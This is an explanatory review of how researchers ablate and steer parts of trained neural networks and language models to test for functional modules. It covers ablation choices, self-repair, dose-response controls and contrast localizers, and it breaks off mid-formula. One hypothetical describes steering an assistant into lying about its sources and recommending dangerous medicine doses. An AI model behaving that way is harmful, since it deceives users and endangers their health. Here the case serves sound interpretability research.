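# Testing trained neural networks for functional modules by ablation and activation

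## What are a functional module, an ablation and a coordinated behaviour?

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs a task well, such as classifying photographs or continuing a text, but nobody assigns roles to the units. The trained network may have separate parts for separate abilities, or each ability may be spread across the whole network. Researchers try to find out which is true with methods similar to those used in neurology and physiology. They disable part of the network, or force it to be active, and record which behaviours change.

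A functional module is a part of a network that carries out one function and whose removal impairs that function much more than others. Suppose a few units in a language model only carried the plus sign from one layer to the next. Removing them would ruin addition and leave translation intact, but they would not be a module for addition, because other units would do the adding.

### The parts of a network

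The numbers in a network are either weights, which stay fixed once training ends, or activity, which changes with every input. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the signals it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function and sends the result on.

The transformer is the design behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Attention heads do part of this computation by moving information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "she" can pick up facts about a woman named in the previous sentence. A feed-forward block, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), does the rest, processing one token at a time. Each hidden unit in this block is an MLP neuron,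 which responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds back a fixed vector scaled by the strength of its response.

A recurrent network reads its input in steps and carries a hidden state from one step to the next. In the simplest version the state at step *t* is

*h*ₜ = tanh(*W x*ₜ + *U h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*),

where *x*ₜ is the current input, *W* and *U* are learned weight matrices and *b* is a learned offset. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control what the state keeps and what it discards.

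### Why structure and function can come apart

Engineers and neuroscientists use "modular" for two different properties. A structural module is a set of units with strong connections to each other and weak connections to everything else. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early paper that two later ones replaced, finds such sets from the learned weights alone, without reference to a task. Its method treats the network as a graph and divides it into groups so as to cut the least connection weight relative to the total weight attached to each group. After training and the deletion of 90% of their weights, small image classifiers often divided more cleanly than any of 320 randomly shuffled copies, though they remained fairly monolithic in absolute terms. Researchers can identify a functional module only by what the network can and cannot do without it.

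Strong structure does not guarantee separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this on a deliberately simple recurrent network. Two groups of 25 neurons each saw one handwritten digit, and the network had to report one digit or the other depending on whether the two had the same parity. Each group therefore needed a single bit from its neighbour: odd or even. The experimenters controlled *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that actually existed, and with it a standard measure of structural modularity,

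*Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*),

which runs from 0 when every cross-connection exists to 1/2 when none does. With a tenth of the connections in place *Q* is about 0.41, a value that normally counts as very modular. At that level the groups still showed only weak specialisation. Three measures agreed on this: how well a separate classifier could read each digit from a group's activity, how much accuracy fell when the experimenters silenced a group, and how steady a group's activity stayed when only the other digit changed.

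*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the experiment with 100 neurons in each group, found a higher threshold still. Two of the three measures began to rise only above *Q* = 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections existed. This is probably because information leaked between the groups. The task required only one bit to cross, but the spare connections could carry much more, and nothing in training discouraged this. When both groups saw both digits, specialisation depended mainly on making each group too small to recognise the two digits by itself. These are toy networks, and the exact thresholds probably mean little for other networks, but the results show that a network's wiring alone cannot establish whether it has functional modules.

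A functional module need not be a structural one. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, point out that two functions can use the same units but different weights, in which case the units may do little more than pass signals along. They trained ordinary networks to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations, and then searched for the weights that each operation needed. The two sets of weights overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. The networks had therefore partly separated the operations without a built-in partition, although Csordás and colleagues doubted that the separation was clean enough to change one operation without disturbing the other.

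### Taking a part out and switching it on

Ablation means replacing the activity or weights of a chosen part of a network so that it no longer carries its normal information. The replacement may be zero, an average or a value from another input, and the choice can alter the result. Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" to mean building and training variants of a model with a component changed or left out. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) observes that this is closer to a search over designs than to what a physiologist does. Ablation in the physiologist's sense damages the network after it has been trained.

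Steering is the opposite intervention. The experimenter adds to the activity of a neuron or a direction, or fixes it at a chosen value, in order to switch a behaviour on or off. (A direction is a particular combination of many neurons' activity, so steering along it may change all of them a little.)

A part of a network is necessary for a function if removing it breaks the function, and sufficient if keeping it and removing the rest preserves the function. Neither property implies the other. If a network holds two complete copies of an adding circuit, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. If adding takes two stages in different places, each stage is necessary but neither is sufficient. Steering does not establish sufficiency in this sense, because the rest of the network is still there and may perform most of the computation once the chosen part triggers it.

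Csordás and colleagues used a learned mask to test both sufficiency and necessity. They froze a trained network's weights and learned which ones to keep or delete. Training rewarded the masked network for performing a target task and applied a small penalty for each weight kept. Running the network with only the kept weights tests sufficiency. Inverting the mask, which removes exactly those weights, tests necessity. The order matters somewhat because training the mask rewards sufficiency directly but does not ensure that the network will fail without the chosen weights.

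### Single and double dissociation

In an invented example, a network can add numbers and translate single words from French. An experimenter picks out two equal groups of hidden units, A and B, and removes one group at a time. Each cell of the table gives accuracy before and after the removal.

| | Addition | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A removed** | 98% → 12% | 96% → 94% |
| **Group B removed** | 98% → 95% | 96% → 20% |

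The top row alone is a single dissociation, in which one lesion impairs one task and spares another. This could mean that A is an addition module, but it could also mean that addition is the more fragile task and that any damage of this size would impair it first. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* (Hobot, Klincewicz et al., 2021) raises a related problem for experiments that use magnetic pulses to disturb activity in a small area of a person's brain. The area may contribute to a task even when the disturbance has no visible effect, because the task may be too easy or too insensitive to register it.

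The bottom row shows that removing B spared addition, which is evidence against the explanation that addition is merely fragile. Together, the two rows make a double dissociation, in which damage to A impairs the first task and spares the second, while damage to B does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example of patients with damage to Broca's area, who have trouble producing speech, and patients with damage to Wernicke's area, who have trouble understanding it. Neuropsychologists have long treated this pattern as the best evidence that two functions are independent, though *Systemic neuropsychology* cites an older literature in which networks without separable parts also produce it.

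Measured results can be as clear-cut as those in the invented table. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM to add two separate pairs of numbers at once and found the weights that each pair needed. Deleting the first pair's weights left accuracy at 2% on that pair and 100% on the second. Deleting the second pair's weights left accuracy at 99% on the first pair and 2% on the second. An ordinary feed-forward network showed the same pattern less clearly, with accuracy of about 20% on the pair whose weights were deleted and a little over 90% on the other.

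The result is odd because both pairs call for the same operation. The network had learned addition twice, in different weights, and the experimenters counted this as a failure to reuse what it had learned. The double dissociation is real, but it separates two sets of inputs and outputs rather than two abilities. Anyone reading such a table has to check what else differs between its columns besides the named function.

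### Skills and coordinated behaviour packages

Addition and translation are single skills, and a test can score how well a network performs each one. Some changes to a network affect several behaviours at once. For example, steering one direction in a language model might turn a courteous and accurate assistant into a sneering one that lies about its sources and recommends dangerous doses of medicine. Rudeness, dishonesty and reckless advice are distinct behaviours, since a model could be rude but truthful, or polite but reckless. If they nevertheless appear or disappear together when an experimenter activates or ablates one part of the network, they form a coordinated behaviour package.

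Behaviours can fail together without forming a package. A model will usually lose two-digit and three-digit addition together because they are two measurements of one skill. A badly damaged model may also start giving rude, false and reckless answers because it has become worse at everything, so the experimenter needs to show that unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, survive. Testing for a package therefore requires a wider table than the one above, with a column for each behaviour that should change and further columns for behaviours that should not.

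A part that controls a persona may also do a different kind of job from a module for addition, which has to carry out the addition itself. It might only select among skills located elsewhere in the network, such as composing an insult or a lie. In that case, ablating the part should remove the persona but leave the model able to write an insult when a user asks for one.

### From brain injury to damaged networks

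*Embodied Cognition* traces the reasoning behind lesion tests to the nineteenth century, when Marc Dax and Paul Broca connected the loss of speech with damage to the left frontal part of the brain. Karl Lashley later argued instead that the brain works as a whole. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the localising side its best-known definition of a module. His modules respond only to a particular kind of input, have restricted access to information held elsewhere and run independently of other processes. He also took them to be innate and hard-wired. A functional module in a trained network meets a much weaker standard. It cannot be innate in Fodor's sense if training produced it, and a lesion test does not show what information it can access. The test mainly examines what Béna and Goodman call separate modifiability, which means that damage to one module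 should leave the others working.

Psychologists were damaging artificial neural networks by the late 1970s, and the practice spread as interest in such models surged in the 1980s and 1990s. Most wanted to explain patients rather than map the networks. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) describes the usual method, which is to train a network on a simplified version of a human task, damage it, compare its errors with those of people with brain injuries, and draw conclusions about the mind. In an early example from 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice studied deep dyslexia. People with this disorder misread words both by meaning ("river" as "ocean") and by appearance ("scandal" as "sandals"), and they usually have a cluster of other symptoms. It was unclear why these symptoms occur together.

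In Hinton and Shallice's experiment, described in detail in Plaut and Shallice's *Deep Dyslexia* (1993), a network learned to turn the spelling of 40 short words into patterns over 68 features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "found on farms". A loop of extra units pulled a slightly wrong pattern towards the nearest correct one. Hinton and Shallice then removed units or connections at random, or added noise to the weights, in one part of the network after another. With one exception, every type of lesion produced errors of meaning, errors of appearance and mixed errors at rates above chance. Damage near the spelling end produced relatively more errors of appearance, and damage near the meaning end relatively more errors of meaning. So a cluster of symptoms need not point to one damaged part. This matters for coordinated behaviour packages because behaviours that change together under one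 lesion may change together under most others too.

In the same study, after damage to the connections leading from the loop back to the meaning units, the network still got 75% of food words right, against 34% for the next-best category. By the definition of selective damage alone, something in the network appeared to treat food separately. But when Hinton and Shallice trained a second copy from different random starting weights and made the same lesion, food words had no advantage. The advantage in the first copy therefore came from its particular training run, rather than from the task or the network's design.

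By 2018 the purpose had shifted towards understanding the networks themselves. Lillian and colleagues studied a controller that guides a robot's metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. They trained the controller from scratch five times, divided the neurons of one late layer into ten groups, and set each group's weights to zero in turn. Removing a group pushed the robot's movement in one consistent direction whatever the camera image showed, and only a few groups had a large effect. When they sorted all fifty lesions by their effects, they found six types, each present in at least four of the five controllers, which makes the result less likely to be an accident of training than if they had tested a single network. Lillian and colleagues concluded that the controller, like the brain, localises its functions. The evidence for this is thin, because the six types were not sharply separated,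 and neurons so close to the output will tend to push the movement one way or another whether or not they form a unit. Also, no lesion abolished a movement, and the controller had no second task that a lesion could have spared.

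## How is part of a network removed or switched on, and how can that mislead?

Lillian and colleagues disabled parts of their robot controller by setting weights to zero. However, no value in a neural network means "this part is missing", not even zero. The later layers process whatever number the experimenter puts in as an ordinary signal. The damage that follows may come from losing the part's information or from the number itself, and it can be hard to tell which.

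### What to put in place of the missing activity

Ablating part A of a network replaces its activity on input *x*, written *A*(*x*), with another value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual ways of choosing that value and proposes another, optimal ablation.

| Ablation | Value put in place of *A*(*x*) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of *A* over many inputs |
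| Resample | *A*(*x*′), where *x*′ is another input drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | *A*(π(*x*)), where π(*x*) is a minimally different version of *x* |
| Optimal | the constant *a*\* that does the least damage |

The main test case is indirect object identification, a task that recurs throughout this literature. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". For counterfactual ablation, the experimenter runs the same sentence with other names and copies a part's activity from that run into the original one. The copied activity still fits a sentence about two people and a store but carries the wrong names, so the network stays close to its normal operation. The method requires a suitable partner for every input, which is easy to devise for names but hard for less clearly defined abilities.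 It also removes only the information that differs between the two sentences.

Zero ablation can mislead when a part's activity is normally far from zero. For example, suppose a neuron's activity *a* averages 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Later layers receive a nearly constant input from it, and training has adjusted their weights to that input. One later unit computes max(0, *s* + *a* − 4), where *s* is a signal from elsewhere that is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. When *a* is close to 4, the unit more or less passes *s* along. Zero ablation moves *a* to 8 standard deviations below its mean, far outside its range in training. The unit then computes max(0, *s* − 4), which is 0 for both kinds of subject. The network starts to make agreement errors, and the experimenter may conclude that the neuron handles plurals, although it carries no information about them. Mean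 ablation, which sets *a* to 4, would not have caused these errors.

Li and Janson call the loss of a part's information "deletion" and the effect of a misleading replacement "spoofing". A spoofed network may treat one input as if it were another, or receive a combination of signals that no input could produce. Resampling, which replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input, avoids values that never occur but can still spoof. For example, if the replacement activity carries the name "Susan", later layers may make the network more likely to output "Susan".

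Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing to a minimum. It holds the part at the constant

*a*\* = arg minₐ E[*L*(*M*(*X*; *A* = *a*), *M*(*X*))],

where *M*(*X*) is the intact network's output on an input *X* from the task, *M*(*X*; *A* = *a*) is its output with the part held at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are. No formula gives *a*\* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks. A constant cannot carry information about the input, so the deletion is complete. Zero, mean and resample ablation delete everything too, and none of them can do less damage than *a*\*, because each uses either one constant or a random mixture of constants. Any extra damage must therefore come from spoofing.

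For the median attention head or MLP block on the names task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. So about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical part, and most of the damage from resampling or mean ablation, did not come from losing the information the part carried. The ranking of parts by damage also depended on the method. Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

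The choice of ablation method can change how good a published finding looks. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand a circuit for the names task, meaning a small set of components and connections that should be enough to perform it. Researchers test such a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson could find had 29% less error than the hand-made one, so the original researchers had come fairly close. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, circuits smaller than the hand-made one had 84–85% less error, which makes the hand-made circuit look poor. Other conclusions depend less on the method. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with counterfactual, mean and zero ablation when small sets of neurons were removed from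 six larger models. Ablation is probably more reliable for showing which tasks are harmed most than for measuring how much a part matters.

A drawback of optimal ablation for testing modules is that the best constant depends on the task. In a table showing the effect of one lesion on several tasks, the lesion would therefore differ slightly from column to column, unless the experimenter fits one constant to all the tasks together.

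### Removing a direction, adding a vector and clamping a neuron

The same problem arises when the target is a direction. Let *v* be a vector of length 1 along the direction, *a* the layer's activity and μ its average. Li and Janson use a projection that amounts to

*a*′ = *a* − [*v* · (*a* − μ)] *v*.

This sets the activity along *v* to its average and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with μ = (4, 1), *a* = (5, 2) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The activity along *v* exceeds its average by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the result is (5, 2) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.16, 0.88). Both neurons change, but neither loses its whole signal. A simpler version, zero ablation along a direction, leaves out μ and computes *a* − (*v* · *a*)*v*. It carries the same risk as ordinary zero ablation when the average along *v* is far from zero.

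Steering can add a scaled vector to the residual stream, *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, or clamp a neuron at a fixed value. Adding 6 to the hypothetical neuron's activation raises it to about 10 and preserves its variation from input to input. Clamping it at 10 also raises the activation but removes that variation, as an ablation does.

A push of 6 may be enormous for one neuron and trivial for another, because each neuron writes its own vector *w* into the residual stream and these vectors differ in length. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, correct for this by adding

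Δ*a* = *d* · *m* / ‖*w*‖

to the neuron's activity. Here *m* is the typical length of the residual vector after that layer, ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*, and *d* is the dose. At a dose of 0.3 the neuron writes an extra vector 30% as long as a typical residual vector, whichever neuron the experimenter has chosen. The formula makes pushes comparable between neurons. It does not show whether a neuron ever contributes that much by itself.

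### How self-repair hides a part that the network uses

Even a well-chosen replacement can understate what a part does, because later parts may make up for its loss within the same run. Researchers first noticed this self-repair in 2022, in GPT-2 small on the names task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named it after the monster that grew new heads and measured it in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

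The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and recorded the logit of its preferred answer, which is the answer's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. They then measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit, which they could calculate without removing anything because the residual stream is a running sum. The total effect is how much the logit falls when they replace the layer's output with activity from other prompts and let the later layers react. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of input they use.

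In one example, after McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the same answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. Such reactions were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that contributed 1 to the logit would thus appear to contribute only 0.3. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so training with missing units cannot explain the effect.

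Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single attention heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed it, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

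Part of the repair is a by-product of arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual vector by a number *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor *S*′ is smaller and everything that remains grows. In a head from the last layer, with no other component after it,

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE.

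Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.3 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Then Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.3 = −0.006. The 2% change in the divisor hides almost all of the head's effect, even though no other part of the network has compensated for its removal. Across many layers, LayerNorm offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as only a rough indication. They advise against zero ablation because it disturbed the divisor most.

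Research from 2026 has focused on which parts of a network compensate when others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the names task in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads normally write the correct name. Removing all three changes the margin between the correct and the competing name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate for their loss. This can make the three heads look almost unnecessary. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

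Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring the effect of removing each head, first from the intact network and then from a network already missing the three main heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact network scored 0.67. They also prove that no score based on a single head's activity, gradient or ablation in the intact network can always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head. A search that removes one part at a time can therefore miss such a backup, however carefully the experimenter chooses the replacement value.

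Many apparent backups may never have been dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. For most units the contribution followed a straight line,

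*E*(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 when the core neurons carry their normal signal, 0 when they carry none and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite verdict. The constants "own" and γ belong to the later unit. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 units, and in 52 of these it was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call those 52 counterweights, because they pull against the core neurons in normal running as well. If a core neuron adds 1 to the correct answer and a counterweight subtracts 0.7, removing the neuron costs only 0.3, though nothing new has switched on. Rushing and Nanda had described the same arithmetic in their study.

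The straight line also predicted measurements at intermediate signal strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had left out when fitting it. The proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere, since they selected units whose output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsehood. On the names task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. This does not rule out true backups, but Rushing and Nanda had already seen the backup heads moving names in other text, so these heads are probably not fully dormant. A network with a dormant backup has a spare copy of the function, while a network with a counterweight has one copy and a part that constantly opposes it. In both cases, ablating the main part makes it look less important than it is.

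This kind of opposition may be common even in unaltered networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write into the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network partly reversed what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote something in the same direction as the missing part. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's repair on the names task.

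### How strong steering gives a part a role it never plays

Strong steering can cause the opposite error, making a part look important for something it never normally does. Suppose another later unit computes max(0, *a* − 7) from the invented neuron's activity *a*, and promotes insults when its output is above 0. In normal running, *a* stays near its average of 4 and the unit outputs 0, because 7 is six standard deviations above that average. If the experimenter clamps the neuron at 10, the unit outputs 3 and the model becomes rude. This shows that the neuron can cause rudeness, but not that it does so in normal running.

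Steering often takes pushes of about this size. Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective steering required up to ten times a feature's highest normal activity. They suggest that weaker pushes fail because the next layer cancels them, and they found that this correction began to weaken once a layer's contribution more than doubled. Their explanation is still a conjecture. If it is right, a push strong enough to change behaviour will often have overwhelmed the network's normal corrections.

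A large push also weakens signals unrelated to the target. LayerNorm divides the whole residual vector by its length, so a push that doubles the length halves every other signal. A behaviour may then disappear because its signal is too faint, even if the steered part has no connection with it. An electrode in an animal's brain causes a similar problem when it excites fibres that only pass through the target area.

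### Dose-response curves and random controls

One remedy is to apply the intervention at several strengths and see where the effect begins. Ahmad and colleagues place ablation and steering on the same scale, with the formula

λ = 2(*m* − *r*) / (*a*′ − *a*).

Here *a* is the neuron's activity on a statement, *a*′ is its activity on the partner statement with the opposite truth value, *m* is the midpoint between them, and *r* is the value the experimenter puts in. Suppose the invented neuron sits at 4.5 for true statements and 3.5 for false ones. Zero ablation gives λ = 2(4 − 0)/(3.5 − 4.5) = −8 for a true statement and λ = +8 for a false one. In both cases, the experimenter meant to remove the signal but has instead sent the signal for "false" at eight times its normal strength. Setting the neuron to 4 would give λ = 0 and remove the signal. Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight-line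 response flattened out somewhere beyond λ = −1, so a result at −8 is a poor guide to what the neuron does in its normal range.

Chawla and Dhiman ran a dose-response test on a single neuron in Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that played a character texting a friend. Three other language models rated each reply from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), with the condition hidden. As the dose rose from 0 to 0.4, the replies generally became more distant, with some reversals. At 0.5, they became vaguer and less coherent but no more distant. An experimenter who tested only the highest dose might have mistaken this vagueness for distance.

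Random controls show how much effect any similar disturbance would have. When the chosen neuron was steered at a dose of 0.3, one rater gave the replies an average distance of 2.96, against 1.12 without steering. Three random neurons from the same layer, pushed equally hard, produced averages between 1.29 and 2.00. The chosen neuron had the largest effect, but one random neuron shifted the average nearly half as far. The comparison used only nine prompts, each run three times, and three random neurons are few for estimating what an arbitrary neuron would do.

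For ablation, the control should match the amount of damage as well as the number of parts removed. Removing random heads often has little effect, so almost any important set will stand out by comparison. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched their main heads in damage to the task, change in the model's output and depth in the network. After removing these matched sets, their method no longer found the backups, scoring 0.40 on average compared with about 0.94 for the main heads. So the backups became important because those particular heads were removed, rather than because of how much the removal disrupted the network.

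A lesion can also be so severe that no comparison between tasks is possible. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the top 1% of the weights that mattered across several languages in Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary would score roughly 150,000, so the lesioned model was worse than random. In contrast, lesions to weights that mattered mainly for one language left the model's overall function intact.

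Tests of unrelated abilities help to detect such general damage, but they can mislead too. In Chawla and Dhiman's experiment, the unsteered character answered "what is 9 times 6" correctly in all three trials, and in eight of nine when random neurons were pushed. With the chosen neuron at a dose of 0.3, it answered correctly in only one of three. Some of its replies were "Who cares about math", but whenever it gave a number, the number was right, so the low score doesn't show that its arithmetic was damaged.

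## How are the parts behind a named ability found?

An experimenter who wants to ablate the part of a language model behind grammar or arithmetic first has to find it. A model with 8 billion parameters has hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, and testing each one separately would mean running the model once for every neuron on every test input. Researchers therefore rank the neurons or other parts by a score that takes less computation, and ablate only those at the top. Three kinds of score start from an ability named in advance: localizers, attribution patching and learned weight masks. They measure different things, so they can pick out different parts of the same network.

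### Localizers

A localizer is a contrast between two sets of inputs. One set engages an ability, and the other resembles the first as closely as possible without engaging that ability. Neuroscientists use localizers to find the brain's language network. A volunteer in a scanner reads sentences and lists of made-up words, and the regions that respond more strongly to the sentences count as that person's language network.

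AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave 18 language models the same test. Each model read 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words. The researchers recorded the residual stream after every layer and treated each number in it as one unit. A model with 32 layers and a residual vector of 4,096 numbers thus has 131,072 units. For each unit they computed Welch's *t*,

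*t* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂),

where *x̄*₁ and *x̄*₂ are the unit's average activity on sentences and on non-words, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of inputs. Suppose a unit averages 2.0 on sentences and 1.2 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on both. Then *t* is about 11. The units with the highest *t*, at most 1% of the total, became the model's "language network".

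These units are numbers in the residual stream, not MLP neurons. The stream is a running sum, so replacing one number discards what every earlier layer added to it. Lesioning 1% of the units is therefore probably more severe than it sounds.

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the selected units in ten of the models and, for comparison, equal numbers of random units. They measured performance on three sets of language tests, mainly of grammar. The table gives the average score for three of the models, whose names include their size in billions of parameters.

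| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |

Removing just 163 units from LLaMA-2-7B lowered its score by 21 points. Removing the same number from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score by less than 2 points, though it too lost far more when the top 1% of units were removed than when a random 1% were. Removing random units did little harm to most models, but Gemma-2B lost 9 points.

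The selected units clearly matter for language, but it is less clear whether they matter for language specifically. The intact models all continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its top 1% of units, Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model in this state cannot understand a question, and so fails every task posed in words. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe. The definition of a functional module requires other abilities to survive its removal, so the experiment shows that these units are necessary for language but not that they are a language module.

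The researchers then borrowed two more localizers. For reasoning, they compared 100 hard sums using numbers between 100 and 200 to 100 easy sums using numbers up to 20. In people, this contrast picks out the multiple demand network, a set of regions that respond more strongly as a task gets harder. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, they compared ten stories about a person who holds a false belief to ten stories about an outdated photograph or map. They removed the top 1% of units for each contrast in ten models.

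On multiple-choice maths questions, the results varied between models:

- Phi-3.5-Mini fell from 40% to 32%, while random lesions left it at 42%.
- Qwen2.5-3B fell from 49% to 40%, but random lesions lowered its score just as much.
- Falcon-7B scored 25% before any lesion. Guessing among four answers gives the same score, so the model had no measurable ability to lose.

AlKhamissi and colleagues expected a demand network to matter most for the hardest questions, and they list Phi-3.5-Mini among three models as fitting this pattern. But in their detailed results for that model, ablation lowered accuracy by 14 points on the easiest questions and by less than 5 on the hardest. Accuracy on the hardest questions had less room to fall, however, because the intact model answered only 32% of them correctly.

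The theory-of-mind results were no more consistent. In the test stories, someone moves an object, and the model must identify where another character thinks it is. On the false-belief questions, where the character missed the move, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 79% to 64% without its selected units and to 70% after random lesions. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the selected units lowered the score by 5 points, and removing random units lowered it by 35. Phi-3.5-Mini fell from 51% to 18% after either kind of lesion, while its score on true-belief questions, where the character saw the move, rose from 86% to about 97%. A model that always named the object's real location would produce similar scores, so the lesions may have changed how the model guesses rather than removed an ability to track beliefs.

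*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test by a team that included two of the same researchers. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model, they set to zero the 1% of units with the highest *t*, the 1% with the lowest *t*, or a random 1%, drawn 15 times per model. They then measured theory of mind and mathematical reasoning, with three benchmarks for each.

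Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing the controls. On the text-only maths benchmark, removing the units with the lowest *t* did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or random ones. Removing units from the maths localizer reduced accuracy on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing units from the theory-of-mind localizer did.

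A unit that responds equally to easy and hard sums has a *t* near 0, whereas one with a *t* of −11 responds much more strongly to easy sums. Jamaa and colleagues describe the units with the lowest *t* as the least active and were surprised that they mattered, but easy sums are still arithmetic, so a unit that prefers them may well contribute to mathematics. The comparison with random units does not have this problem, and its result also counted against the localizer.

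The number of inputs may explain part of the failure. With ten stories in each set instead of 240 sentences, the unit in the earlier example would have an expected *t* of about 2.2. If no unit in the model had a real preference, about 1,300 of the 131,072 would still exceed 2.55 by chance, which is enough to fill the top 1%. A localizer that takes a fixed share of units always returns a set, whether or not the network contains anything specialised. More stories would reduce the noise but would not help with the maths contrast, which already had 100 sums on each side. The maths contrast itself may be flawed, because a unit can distinguish large numbers from small ones without adding them.

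### Attribution patching

A localizer ignores the model's answer. Attribution patching takes it into account by estimating what counterfactual ablation would do, which is to swap a neuron's activity for its activity on a minimally different input. The experimenter needs pairs of inputs with different correct answers, such as "The key", which calls for "is", and "The keys", which calls for "are". The score for one neuron on one pair is

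score = (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*m*/∂*a*.

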